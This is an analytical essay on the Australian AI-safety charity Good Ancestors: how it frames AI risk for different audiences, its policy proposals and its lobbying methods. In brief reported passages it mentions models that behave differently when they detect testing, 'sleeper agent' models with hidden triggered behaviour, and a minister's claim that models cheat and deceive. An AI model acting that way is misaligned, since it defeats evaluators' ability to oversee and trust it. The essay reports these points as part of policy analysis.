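In January 2025, Good Ancestors put economic gain first in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26*, a summary of its submission to the Treasury. The summary has the heading "AI as an Economic Opportunity". The charity argued that AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, depending on how quickly people adopted it. It saw distrust as the main obstacle to adoption, and argued that an AI safety institute would address public concerns, so people would adopt safe AI sooner and the country would be richer.

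The step from the institute to public trust is doubtful because the summary has no estimate of how much trust an institute would create. The charity instead calculated that the institute's cost of A$8–50 million a year would be 0.001–0.1% of the entire economic value of AI. This comparison makes the proposal look better than it should, because the institute's benefit is only the additional value that comes from the trust it creates, which may be a small part of the total. The estimate of the value of faster adoption also came from the Tech Council of Australia, which represents companies that would gain from it.

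Catastrophic risk appears in the fourth of Good Ancestors' five reasons, as grounds for having technical experts inside government. Shulman and Thornley argued for spending to reduce such risks because it would prevent deaths, but the charity's summary for the Treasury does not estimate how many. The summary makes faster adoption the measure of success, which is a drawback for anyone who fears loss of control. A Treasury official who accepted that measure could reasonably prefer a body that reassures the public to one that looks for dangerous behaviour in new models.

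Three months later, *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) appeared in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank. It supports the campaign's demands and mentions its open letter. Australia had promised Britain, South Korea and other partners that it would create an institute, and the article warns against breaking promises to allies while international norms are eroding. It argues that American companies were less likely to deal with AI's dangers themselves because the United States was deregulating AI and racing China. Relying on other countries for technical knowledge would also leave Australia exposed, it adds, because governments had used such dependence as leverage in other areas of security.

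The article gives a tactical reason for putting the institute ahead of an AI Act. A trade association whose members include Google and Meta had complained to the American government about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI, while the two countries were at odds over trade. An institute would impose nothing on those companies, and it might be called a security institute, as Britain's was by then. The article lists loss of control among the dangers, but the word "existential" appears only in the subtitle of Toby Ord's book. The article quotes Ord on Australia having "little say" over systems that will affect its future. A reader concerned about national independence could accept the whole case without ever having thought about extinction.

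Four months later, in *Horizon 2*, Good Ancestors asked 64 experts in AI, security, law and public policy about the danger from five threats over a five-year period. They rated loss of control the least likely to do at least moderate harm in Australia in that time, with 18% calling such harm likely or probable. They also rated it the most severe, with 54% expecting catastrophic harm if it happened. On the charity's scale, however, "catastrophic" begins at just over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion of economic damage, so an event that killed 1,500 Australians would be in the same category as human extinction. The scale suits a department that plans for terrorism and cyber attacks, but it doesn't separate extinction from much smaller disasters, which is the distinction that matters most to longtermists.

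In its April 2026 submission on a minister's powers to restrict risky suppliers to critical infrastructure, Good Ancestors treated AI as one national security threat among several. It warned that the energy, water, communications and transport networks might all come to depend on one company's model. If somebody compromised the model, or if foreign law forced its developer to allow interference, the harm could spread across all of them "within hours". The charity also mentioned "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. The submission doesn't mention loss of control or extinction.

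### What journalists and supporters heard

The charity was blunter with journalists. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sadler said that the government "has its head in the sand" about AI risks. In the same release, Journal of Cyber Policy's *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland compared a safety test to a job interview. He said that models could now tell when someone was testing them, so good answers did not prove that they would behave well afterwards. Later that month, the charity made much the same criticism to Home Affairs, describing the government's cyber strategy as a posture of "watch and wait", but it included references and offered to discuss them.

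Supporters heard more about the distant future. Sadler's Effective Altruism Forum profile, under the name greg s, says that he works full-time "advocating for longtermist policies in Australia". The Good Ancestors Project, the fiscal sponsor from which the charity grew, sold its spare office furniture to raise money for "effective longtermist charities", according to its page *Good Ancestors Office Fundraiser*. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear when this language was in use. In 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten explained its grant to Sadler. Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Greg Sadler* quotes the blog as saying that Good Ancestors works with politicians and their staff to bring "the x-risk/alignment perspective" into Australian policy. X-risk is short for existential risk, and alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The wording is the funder's, but it shows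 what at least one donor thought it was paying for in the same year that the Treasury was reading about economic growth.

Supporters also heard a different account of why Australia matters. The July 2023 press release described Australia as failing to keep up. On the forum, Sadler wrote that the government was almost certain to be a "skeptical voice" in international negotiations and could damage global efforts by pushing in the wrong direction. He added that the letter had given campaigners a way to talk to government advisers who were less focused on safety. Sadler could believe both accounts, but the one for supporters explains why someone who wants to protect humanity should spend money in Canberra, which Australian ministers don't need explained to them.

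None of this amounts to hiding the charity's purpose. The charity was as open about existential risk in its New South Wales submission as it was with donors, and anyone can read the forum. But an official who read only the 2026 submission would not learn that the charity's interest in AI began with its concern for the long-term future.

### Why the wording changed

The simplest explanation is that the charity chose the argument most likely to persuade each reader. Sadler came close to describing this practice in a forum comment, posted as greg s, about far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that may be able to disinfect the air in occupied rooms. He wrote that governments might be unlikely to install it purely for use in a pandemic, even if the cost-benefit case was robust. His hunch was that advocates would succeed only if they could also promise fewer colds and flus in ordinary years. The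 pre-budget submission has the same structure, with economic growth in place of fewer colds. Although this was a hunch about another technology, the comment is the best direct evidence of how he thinks about presenting rare catastrophes to officials.

The campaign's message also changed for the same kind of reader, so different readers cannot be the whole explanation. In July 2023 the campaign asked Husic, then the minister responsible for AI, to recognise existential risks. In May 2025 it sent a letter to his successor, Tim Ayres, on Ayres's first day in the job. *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, reports that the letter said action on safety was necessary for Australia to seize AI's opportunities. The release also warned that low trust threatened the government's productivity agenda. The campaigners may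 have learned from Husic's reaction or noticed what the new government cared about. In either case, they would have been adapting to political circumstances as well as to the reader.

Shorter timelines could also have changed the wording. If dangerous AI might arrive within a few years, it would threaten people alive now, including ministers, so an advocate doesn't need to bring up people born in 2150. Sadler wrote on the forum that AI risks were becoming "more concrete and nearer term", and that effective altruists should therefore spend more of their time getting policies adopted. The charity told donors in 2025 that it had "relatively short policy windows given AI timelines", a policy window being a period when change is unusually achievable. *Horizon 2* said forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-like cognitive abilities, within the current term of government.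 It cited a question about "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, and conceded in a footnote that people dispute what counts as general intelligence. The forecast is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, but citing it shows that the charity wanted officials to plan for AGI within that term.

However, in 2023 the charity already expected trouble soon. In its New South Wales submission, it quoted Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply every missing step in making a biological weapon. In the same submission, the charity gave existential risk as its reason for existing. A catastrophe that killed everyone in 2028 would be just as existential as one in 2100. Shorter timelines can explain why the charity stopped mentioning future generations in its texts, but not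 why it would stop using the word "existential".

It is also possible that the charity's aims really changed. If so, its work should have changed too, but its work on AI stayed largely the same. It asked for a national safety laboratory in 2023 and for a safety institute in 2024 and 2025, and it wrote about loss of control in all three years. The clearest change is that AI came to take up most of its effort, but people who feared extinction would have as much reason to make that change as people who had stopped thinking about it. Texts written to persuade are poor evidence on this question, because a writer can easily change a few words. Better evidence would be whether the charity had ever given up an easy and popular success to work on extinction.

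The documents are also poor evidence of influence. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, told an AI safety forum that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Three years earlier, according to the campaign, a minister from the same party had found such talk darkly negative. After the international AI safety summit of November 2023, Sadler wrote that the community's work had certainly helped make AI safety a normal subject for senior decision-makers, though he admitted that it was hard to calculate what would have happened without it. Charlton may have been persuaded by campaigners, his own officials or three years of news about AI, and his speech would have been much the same in each case.

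## What policies they ask for

Good Ancestors has changed its policy requests less than its reasons for them. Its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* lists an AI safety institute and an AI Act first. It also calls for a stronger voluntary safety standard, a bid to host an international AI safety summit, public investment in computing power and, in the longer term, a global treaty. In submissions to particular inquiries, the charity adds narrower measures, at least one of which would not require a new law.

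### A national AI safety institute

A government that cannot test an AI model has to rely on others to tell it what the model can do. In 2024, Good Ancestors told a Senate inquiry that an Australian institute should evaluate advanced systems, drive research into making them safe, and work with its counterparts abroad. Good Ancestors later complained in *Horizon 2* that Australia relied on foreign institutes and on the AI companies' own laboratories.

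The charity wanted this to be a "technical, not regulatory" body. Companies may show more to testers who cannot fine them, and a government can set up such a body without legislation. But companies can refuse to cooperate unless another law requires their cooperation.

The most obvious objection to an Australian AI safety institute is that it would duplicate existing work, since Britain already has a much larger institute. Good Ancestors answered this objection in emails to ministerial staff, which the federal industry department, DISR (2026), released under freedom of information law. In November 2025 the charity wrote that existing institutes didn't cover every part of AI safety and that an Australian one could take on what they missed. Its example was AI agents, which the charity and a partner, Gradient, had identified as the gap about a year earlier, but other institutes had partly filled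 that gap by the time of the email. This shows how hard it is for a small institute to fill gaps, since larger ones may start work on a neglected subject before it has finished hiring.

In January 2025 the charity suggested a budget of A$8–50 million a year. The institute that the government later created has A$29.4 million over four years, according to *Red warning light*, an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. That is about A$7.4 million a year, just below the charity's range. ADM+S put Canada's budget at around A$50 million over five years and Singapore's at A$11 million a year. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, told senators that the Australian institute would have features comparable to those of its peers, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. The MP Kate Chaney disagreed and argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety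 Institute now could make all the difference* for up to A$100 million a year, mainly because Australia could then lead a fast-growing industry.

The institute's independence is a harder question than its funding. Good Ancestors wanted it to sit within the government's existing cyber security arrangements, which would do little to protect it from pressure by ministers. A minister seeking investment from an AI company might not welcome bad test results for that company's model.

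### What 139 possible recruits wanted

Late in 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed the kind of people the institute would need to hire. It told the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, that such people do not browse public service job advertisements. The charity asked staff at leading AI companies, non-profits, universities and other countries' institutes what would attract them to an Australian institute, what would rule it out, and which risks it should study.

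Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports answers from 139 professionals in AI safety and policy. Strong international connections were the most common attraction, at 67.9%, and a clear mission to deal with catastrophic risks was another. Ninety per cent said an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal breaker. More than half said the same of a budget below A$10 million a year, and the institute's current budget is below that threshold.

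The charity also asked whether the institute should focus on catastrophic risks, such as loss of control, or on broader harms, such as bias and invasions of privacy. Most respondents (58.2%) wanted both, while 30.6% wanted only catastrophic risks and 11.2% only the broader harms. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, has since said she plans to cover both.

These results are useful for writing a job advertisement, but they don't show what the institute should do. The charity chose whom to approach, and people who liked the idea of an institute had more reason to reply. Some questions also asked what would attract "others like them", which mixes a person's own preferences with guesses about colleagues. And respondents could call a small budget a deal breaker without having to turn down a job. A better test would be how many good candidates applied and how many turned down an offer.

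### An AI Act

In 2024 the Australian government proposed its mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. Dogan Kosterit (2026) traces how it moved from that proposal to the National AI Plan of 2025, which relies mostly on existing law. Good Ancestors kept asking for an Act. The version in *Horizon 2* would:

- require leading developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, and a scorecard for each model;
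- allow a minister or regulator to make developers and deployers follow internationally recognised safety standards;
- set tougher requirements for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can strip out their safeguards, and the developer can't recall them.

The second of these is the core of the proposal. In a July 2025 email, the charity explained that Parliament would pass a short Act requiring AI developers to comply with the standards in one piece of delegated legislation and deployers to comply with those in another. Delegated legislation is made by a minister or agency under powers granted by Parliament. When engineers agreed on a better safety test, the minister could adopt it without a new Act. Australia already regulates aircraft, cars and telecommunications in a similar way.

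The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because AI models have no standardised set of evaluations or performance thresholds, as Good Ancestors pointed out in its April 2026 submission on critical infrastructure. Aviation law can adopt standards that engineers have refined for decades. An AI Act passed today would have far less to adopt, so at first its main effect would probably be to make companies publish more.

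Industry's main objection is that Australia does not need the Act. In AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork*, Damian Kassabgi, chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, says that privacy intrusion, copyright breaches and defamation using AI are already illegal. He favours training regulators to apply current law. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, also prefers to rely on existing law, and called for a "gap analysis" before the government added new rules.

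Good Ancestors took up that challenge with its *AI Legislation Stress Test*, the survey that produced the expert ratings in *Horizon 2*. The experts also judged whether current government measures could manage each threat. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% called the measures inadequate for misuse of open-weight models, 80% for AI agents that exceed their authority, and over 93% for loss of control.

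The charity concluded that existing regulators could deal with many AI threats by improving their own rules, but that no regulator is responsible for some risks from general-purpose models. In this, the charity concedes a good deal to Kassabgi. Its conclusion also rests on a survey of opinion, whereas a proper gap analysis would examine the statutes to find out what each regulator could do in a given case. The charity did publish its scenarios so that departments could do this themselves.

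Some legal academics reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Their article in The Conversation, *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, calls the existing-law approach "not well supported". The ADM+S version of the article explains that AI systems are complex and partly autonomous, which makes it hard to say who is liable for what they do. Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. A victim would still have to prove who committed a harmful act, even if Kassabgi is right that the act is already illegal.

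Both sides claim to be defending investment. Opponents expect new duties to make AI more expensive to build and use. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that people in the industry were holding back because they didn't know what the rules would be. Any clear decision would end that uncertainty, including a firm promise never to pass an Act. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that strict safety rules allowed aviation to flourish. This argument does favour regulation, but people were afraid of crashes they could see on the news, whereas they may not connect a model's hidden faults with their own decision to use it.

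Regulation could also put trade at risk, as the American technology companies' complaint to Washington showed in 2025. The charity's answer was to copy recognised international standards, so that nobody could fairly accuse Australia of inventing its own barriers. That might persuade a trade lawyer, but it would do less to restrain an American government that objected to the regulation of its companies in general.

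Australia has still not passed an AI Act, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had proposed AI safety mandates by November 2026, according to The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026).

### Transparency and incident reporting

Two of Good Ancestors' requests would be useful with or without an Act. The charity explained them most fully in its April 2026 submission on risky suppliers. To restrict a supplier, the minister would have to find a material risk to national security. Good Ancestors argued that nobody in government has the information to make that finding for AI.

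The charity's first request was that frontier AI developers be required to disclose each model's capabilities, known weaknesses and safety test results. The AI Safety Institute could then repeat the tests to check the developer's claims. A water company that wanted to use the model could compare the disclosure with its own needs, and the minister would have evidence to act on. Until disclosure is compulsory, the charity wants infrastructure operators to treat a missing or thin safety report as almost certainly an unacceptable risk.

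The second request was a system for reporting AI failures, security breaches and near misses. Australia already has such systems for aircraft accidents and for medical devices that injure patients. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI, and California requires such reports from companies that train the largest models.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a cyber espionage campaign. Good Ancestors gave Anthropic some credit for the disclosure, but pointed out to ministerial staff that it was voluntary and came from only one company, so nobody could tell how often the same thing had happened elsewhere.

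The Australian government does not automatically receive the incident reports that Europe and California already require from the same companies. Opponents could call an Australian requirement duplication, but it should add little work for companies that already prepare these reports. A more serious problem is that companies may hide incidents if reporting them leads to punishment. The charity suggested starting with voluntary reports to an existing agency and making them compulsory later. But it called voluntary disclosure unreliable in the same submission, and the early reports would probably come from the most careful companies and reveal little about the others.

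### AI data centres as critical infrastructure

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 protects services such as electricity, banking and hospitals. Operators of the assets it covers may have to manage risks, report cyber incidents and disclose who owns the assets, and the government can direct the operators in a crisis. Good Ancestors argued in a December 2025 submission, *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, that the Act would miss many of the data centres AI depends on.

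Under section 12F, a data centre counts as critical only if it "wholly or primarily" serves governments or other critical infrastructure, and if the work involves business-critical data. This test suited centres where customers such as banks rented space to store their records, but it may miss centres that run general-purpose AI models. Such a centre may serve millions of ordinary users, with banks and hospitals as a small share of its customers. It may also hold little except the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which may not count as business-critical data. Good Ancestors thought the A$7 billion centre that OpenAI and the Australian company NEXTDC had announced for Sydney would probably fall outside the Act.

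In one of the charity's scenarios, saboteurs disable the cooling at a Tasmanian data centre during a hot summer, and an AI model that hospitals and banks rely on stops working within hours. Ministers can direct the hospitals and banks, but they cannot use section 35AQ of the Act to direct the data centre. In another scenario, a foreign group rents computing power in Sydney and uses it to attack Australian banks. The operator barely knows who its customers are, and the government has no power under the Act to make it cut off the group's access.

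The charity asked Parliament to cover data centres that train or run widely used general-purpose models, regardless of who their customers are. It suggested basing the threshold on model size, computing power or the likely consequences of a failure. Britain classed its data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and Singapore created a category for digital services on which much of the economy depends. A second step would bring the models themselves under the Act, because a data centre's owner cannot fix faults in its tenants' software.

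The case is strong for centres that run models and weaker for those that only train them. If saboteurs cut the power to a training centre, the next model would be delayed, but no hospital would lose a system it is using. An intruder at a training centre could also steal a model or corrupt it before release. Rules against theft and tampering would address that danger, and they can differ from rules for keeping a service running. Operators may already have strong commercial reasons to avoid outages, but those reasons reflect their own losses, not those of a hospital that buys the service through another company.

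### Making developers pay for harm

Suppose a small accounting firm puts an AI assistant on its website and the assistant gives a client ruinous advice. The client will usually seek a remedy from the firm. The firm chose the assistant, but it cannot inspect or retrain the model, and the developer's terms of service may have passed all the risk to the firm.

Good Ancestors argued in its *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, a summary of its submission to a Treasury review in late 2024, that developers should bear the risks their systems create. A developer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money preventing them. The charity added that a regulator must catch risky conduct in most cases and impose penalties large enough to discourage it. For example, if a company gains A$1 million by skipping a safety test and the regulator catches one such company in ten, a penalty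 below A$10 million leaves the company better off on average.

Good Ancestors proposed in *Horizon 2* that each risk should fall on whoever is best placed to manage it. This responds to a concern AI companies can raise, that they don't know what thousands of businesses will do with their models. It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible when a firm uses a general chatbot for work the developer had warned against. The principle is sensible, but there is still plenty of room to disagree about who is best placed to manage a given risk. If an accountant relies on tax rules that an AI assistant invented, the developer could have made the assistant less likely to invent them, and the accountant could have checked its answers.

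The charity also rejected the Treasury's preference for technology-neutral law, which applies the same rules to AI as to any other product. It thought officials were imagining products much less dangerous than the ones coming. When the review appeared in October 2025, the charity complained to ministerial staff that its worked example of AI risk was a robot vacuum cleaner bumping into furniture.

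Liability is a poor way to prevent the catastrophes that worry the charity most. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a company that already stands to lose everything it has is not deterred further by the threat of owing A$10 trillion. Risks on that scale need rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

### Screening imported DNA

Good Ancestors has a much more specific request about synthetic DNA and RNA. Laboratories order these to develop vaccines and improve crops, but someone could also use them to build a pathogen. Many suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, though Australian import rules don't require laboratories to buy from suppliers that check.

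On 4 May 2026 more than 120 people wrote to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, through the campaign Australians for AI Safety. They included Toby Ord, Kate Chaney and Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They argued that knowledge used to be the main barrier to making a biological weapon and that AI was lowering it. In one study they cited, an AI model did better than 94% of experts at solving problems with virology experiments. The test used written answers, so it is better evidence of how well AI can give advice than of whether a beginner could do the work. The signatories concluded that Australia should control the materials, which AI cannot supply.

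The Department of Agriculture's *Importing nucleic acid (genetic material), including synthetic nucleic acid* belongs to its guidance on import permits, so the administrative machinery already exists. Under the proposal it would work like this:

1. A laboratory applies for a permit to import synthetic DNA or RNA.
2. The department grants it on condition that the laboratory uses a supplier that screens orders.
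3. The supplier checks each order and, if it finds a sequence of concern, verifies who the customer is and whether the purpose is legitimate.
4. For higher-risk permits, the department gives priority to an existing background check on the applicant.

The Director of Biosecurity can impose such a condition without new legislation. The signatories also wanted a wider review, partly because a laboratory that makes DNA on its own machine does not import it and so needs no permit. In EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), Sadler said that most Australian researchers already used suppliers that screen, and asked the government to publicise the rule because "screening only deters wrongdoers if they know it's happening".

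Officials from several agencies had been discussing the same problem, according to minutes the Department of Home Affairs released from meetings on synthetic biology and AI. Members stressed that regulation should be proportionate and not hold back a valuable industry. They thought companies might avoid talking to government if they expected new rules. The agriculture department described the American and European approach as putting education ahead of heavier regulation, whereas the letter to Collins said both places were moving towards requiring screening. Both descriptions may be fair, since a government can encourage screening while it drafts a rule. In that case, Australia would be less far behind than the letter implies.

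In the minutes, agriculture officials also said that the traditional suppliers had a good record of screening, but that falling costs had brought new companies into the business. This is the best argument for the proposal, because voluntary screening works only while everyone who sells DNA chooses to do it. In the United States, the chief executives of major AI companies and leading life scientists back GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, so support for mandatory screening is not limited to critics of the AI industry.

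### A permit for AI training and a fund for artists

Good Ancestors supports a change to copyright law that would make it easier to build AI in Australia. Training a model involves copying large amounts of text, music and images, and Australian law has no exception that lets AI companies do this without permission. In a March 2026 email, the charity told Charlton's office that supporting a change was "a slightly uncomfortable landing for us", because it usually called for more regulation of AI companies. It thought the companies had the stronger arguments on this issue, provided the government dealt with the main risks.

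Sadler set out the scheme in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), published in The Strategist in June. A company would apply for a permit to train AI in Australia. It would pay a fee to the government, let Australian rights holders opt out, and meet the government's expectations for data centres and any other conditions in the national interest. In return, it would be protected from copyright claims over its training. A separate public fund would pay artists and writers, modelled on the Public Lending Right, which pays Australian authors whose books are in public libraries.

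In April, Good Ancestors described AI companies paying into a fund for creators, and it polled voters on that version (EIN Presswire, *New polling shows a majority of Australians back copyright reform*, 2026). By May, its proposal sent the fee to general government revenue, which would also finance the fund. The charity said that this gave ministers more freedom and helped to solve problems of constitutional law. It also means that payments to artists aren't tied to what AI companies pay, so a future treasurer could keep the fee and shrink the fund.

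Publishers, broadcasters and music companies objected strongly in the *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026). Its signatories include the music rights body APRA AMCOS, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and the Guardian. They called the scheme a text and data mining exception "by another name", meaning a rule that lets companies copy works for computer analysis without the owner's consent. They argued that:

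- owners would lose the right to refuse, or to negotiate a price;
- companies that had copied works unlawfully in the past might escape liability;
- copyright treaties allow exceptions only in narrow cases, and this one would be broad;
- a fund that paid only Australians would break the treaty rule that countries treat foreign creators like their own.

Sadler replies that companies would pay for a permit, whereas a mining exception would let them use the material for free. That difference matters to the Treasury, but it matters less to a novelist who doesn't want their work in the training data at any price, and an opt-out for Australians doesn't help a novelist in Canada. His argument that licences alone can't solve the problem is stronger. Training uses material from all over the world, and a company that signed every licence on offer could still face claims from owners it had never found.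 He adds that the permit wouldn't let companies bypass paywalls, so they would still have to negotiate for paywalled material.

Musicians and authors have attacked similar proposals from the AI industry. The *Open letter* from ARIA, the Australian recording industry's association, rejects payment through a fund that a technology company could close when it was no longer useful. The author Anna Funder told Lovelace, who writes a newsletter on AI and the creative industries, that artists wanted their rights, not patrons. A fund set up by law would meet ARIA's objection, because a company couldn't close it, but it wouldn't meet Funder's. The government sided with the artists on 15 July 2026, the day after the rights holders' letter, when Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

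### People who want present harms put first

Some critics agree that AI needs regulating but would start with other measures. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that voluntary standards are not achieving much. *Red warning light* lists as next steps a legal duty of care for online platforms and help for people who lack access to digital technology. An academic in AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released* puts privacy reform first. Academics writing in Startup Daily point to deepfakes and bias in automated decisions. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, warns that copyright leaves much First Nations cultural knowledge unprotected.

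None of them has to rely on a forecast, because people are already losing money, privacy or a fair hearing, and a minister can see within a few years whether a new law has helped. The charity's strongest reply is that several of its proposals address both present harms and future risks. An incident reporting system, for example, would record a biased hiring tool as readily as a dangerous agent. The chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, signed the letter on DNA screening, so people who work on present harms do not always see the two agendas as competing.

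An institute with A$7.4 million a year doesn't have the money or staff to study election deepfakes, discrimination, cyber attacks and loss of control all in depth. The choice between them depends partly on how likely the worst outcomes are and partly on how many people one thinks are at stake.

### Which proposals depend on future people

A person could support most of these policies without concern for people not yet born. The table gives the main reason for people alive now to support each one, and what someone who also cared about future generations might add.

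| Proposal | Reason for people alive now | What concern for future people adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Independent tests of AI already in use or about to be | A bigger budget and more work on extinction |
| AI Act | Clear duties where no regulator is responsible | Stricter rules for the most capable models |
| Transparency and incident reporting | Early warning of faults and attacks | Little |
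| Data centres as critical infrastructure | Fewer and shorter failures of essential services | Little |
| Liability for developers | Fairer treatment of customers and small businesses | Little |
| DNA screening | Less chance of an engineered pandemic | More weight on pathogens that could end civilisation |
| Training permit and artists' fund | Investment, and income for artists | Nothing obvious |
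| Treaty to cap AI capability | Less chance of a catastrophe soon | Possibly enough to decide the case |

In its white paper, Good Ancestors proposed a treaty that would ban anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, share the benefits of AI, and keep AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries. The ban would be hard to enforce because governments would have to inspect one another's data centres, and one large country could defeat it by refusing to join. It would also seriously harm people alive today if it delayed cures.

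Whether the cap is worth that sacrifice depends on the risk. If uncapped AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, most people alive today would have good reason to want the cap for their own sake. If the chance were one in a hundred thousand, many would prefer the faster cures, and the case for a cap would have to rest on the future generations who would never exist if everyone died. Australia's vote would have little effect either way, but a longtermist and an ordinary cautious voter are more likely to disagree about this request than about any of the others.

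The permit for AI training fits the charity's founding purpose least well. Sadler argues that a country that hosts training gains influence over frontier AI and secure access to it, and that influence might help prevent a disaster. But cheaper and legally safer training could also bring powerful systems sooner, which anyone afraid of losing control of them should want to avoid.

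## How they reach governments and the public, and who pays

Good Ancestors told donors in 2025 that before it takes up an issue, it looks for a chance of significant impact, a policy window, and an angle from which it could contribute. Its request to screen imported DNA fits this description. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, the government had recently promised biosecurity safeguards in its National AI Plan, and officials could act through an existing permit system without a new law. The charity had already put the idea to a Senate inquiry in 2024 and could use it again when the moment looked better.

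Once it has chosen an issue, the charity adapts existing research and proposals to Australia. It then applies pressure through the media, coalitions and the public (the "outside game"), and its staff deal directly with officials and politicians (the "inside game").

### How officials hear the same idea twice

Good Ancestors uses the term "echoes" for its ideas reaching officials through other people. Suppose the charity wants companies to report serious AI failures. It explains its proposal to academics, churches and other campaigners, some of whom then write to the minister in their own names. When the charity's staff later meet the minister's adviser, she has already heard the idea. Good Ancestors told donors that officials had mentioned hearing "similar" ideas from other sources.

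Advisers have good reason to care how many groups support a proposal, because if only one lobby group does, the minister will have few allies if industry objects. But an adviser who hears an idea from four groups may assume that each worked it out separately. If they all got it from the same charity, their support is real, but they may not have checked the idea independently.

The charity's private lobbying leaves fewer public records. In 2025 it reported about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as before, including more senior ministers, but it did not give the earlier number. Federal ministers do not routinely publish their diaries, and the federal register of lobbyists covers firms that lobby for clients, not charities that lobby for themselves. The best public evidence is correspondence that the industry department released under freedom of information law, which shows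 that the charity wrote to ministerial staff in some detail.

Good Ancestors also says that the government has used its briefs in internal decisions, that government reviews have adopted specific recommendations it made, and that it has briefed Australian delegates to international forums. It told donors that it couldn't share all the evidence in public. That is plausible, because staffers won't keep meeting a charity if they expect it to publicise the meetings, but it leaves donors relying heavily on the charity's word. The charity also says it persuaded the government to change a fund's rules so that grants could address global catastrophic risks, a claim that is easier to check. This is probably the disaster fund that Nathan Ashby's institute was trying to change in 2022. If so, comparing the law before and after would show whether the rules changed, but not whether Good Ancestors was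 responsible.

### Evidence to the Senate in 2024

Anyone can make a submission to a parliamentary inquiry. The committee publishes most of the submissions, calls some of the people who wrote them to give evidence, and makes recommendations that the government does not have to follow. The Senate set up its inquiry into adopting AI on 26 March 2024, with a report due that September. Good Ancestors saw it as a chance to draw attention to AI safety, because the terms of reference included the risks of AI and other countries' approaches to reducing them.

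The charity's written submission focused on how Australia could set up an AI safety institute, and Sadler then gave evidence in person. Harmony Intelligence, whose chief executive also supported an institute, made its own opening statement, and Good Ancestors published both opening statements alongside its submission. This was a public example of the echo method, since senators heard much the same request from a charity and a technology company.

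One senator, the independent David Pocock, recommended that the government create an institute, but neither major party took a definite position in the final report, according to EIN Presswire's *The $600 Billion Question* (2025), one of the campaign's own press releases. Such testimony gives sympathetic politicians arguments and a public record to quote. Campaigners can also cite what comes of it, as they did when they mentioned Pocock's recommendation in two releases during the next election.

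### Workshops for people writing submissions

When Ed Husic's department asked the public for comments in 2023, Good Ancestors Policy ran workshops online and in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere for people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities. Staff explained the process and offered evidence and policy ideas, some from two public databases of proposals. About 50 people had attended by the week before the deadline, according to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*. About 75% said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70% said they probably wouldn't have made one without the workshop.

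If everyone did as they expected, the workshops produced about 23 to 35 extra submissions. The figure is a range because the share of attendees who gave both answers could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. But these were intentions, and people may overestimate how likely they are to finish a submission right after an evening workshop.

The workshops continued the following year. Luke Freeman, whom the charity later listed as staff, advertised one in Sydney for 30 September 2024, four days before comments closed on the proposed mandatory guardrails. Sadler was to give a short talk and hand out "draft materials" to help people prepare submissions.

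Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI*, its summary of the 2023 consultation, describes the workshops as helping people express their personal beliefs, which is in some tension with giving them a draft to follow. Someone who is worried about AI but has never read a discussion paper may well need a draft to get started. But the more closely people follow it, the less their submissions add, because officials are looking for arguments and facts they don't already have. Ten people who describe how AI affects their own work would probably help officials more than fifty who paste in the same paragraph about safety institutes.

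### Open letters and the news

An open letter adds the credibility of its signatories to a small charity's case and gives journalists a reason to call. After the 2023 letter to Husic, Sadler gave interviews to ABC radio in Canberra and nationally, and Guardian Australia mentioned the campaign. The signatories of the 2026 DNA letter included members of parliament, whom the charity also lobbies.

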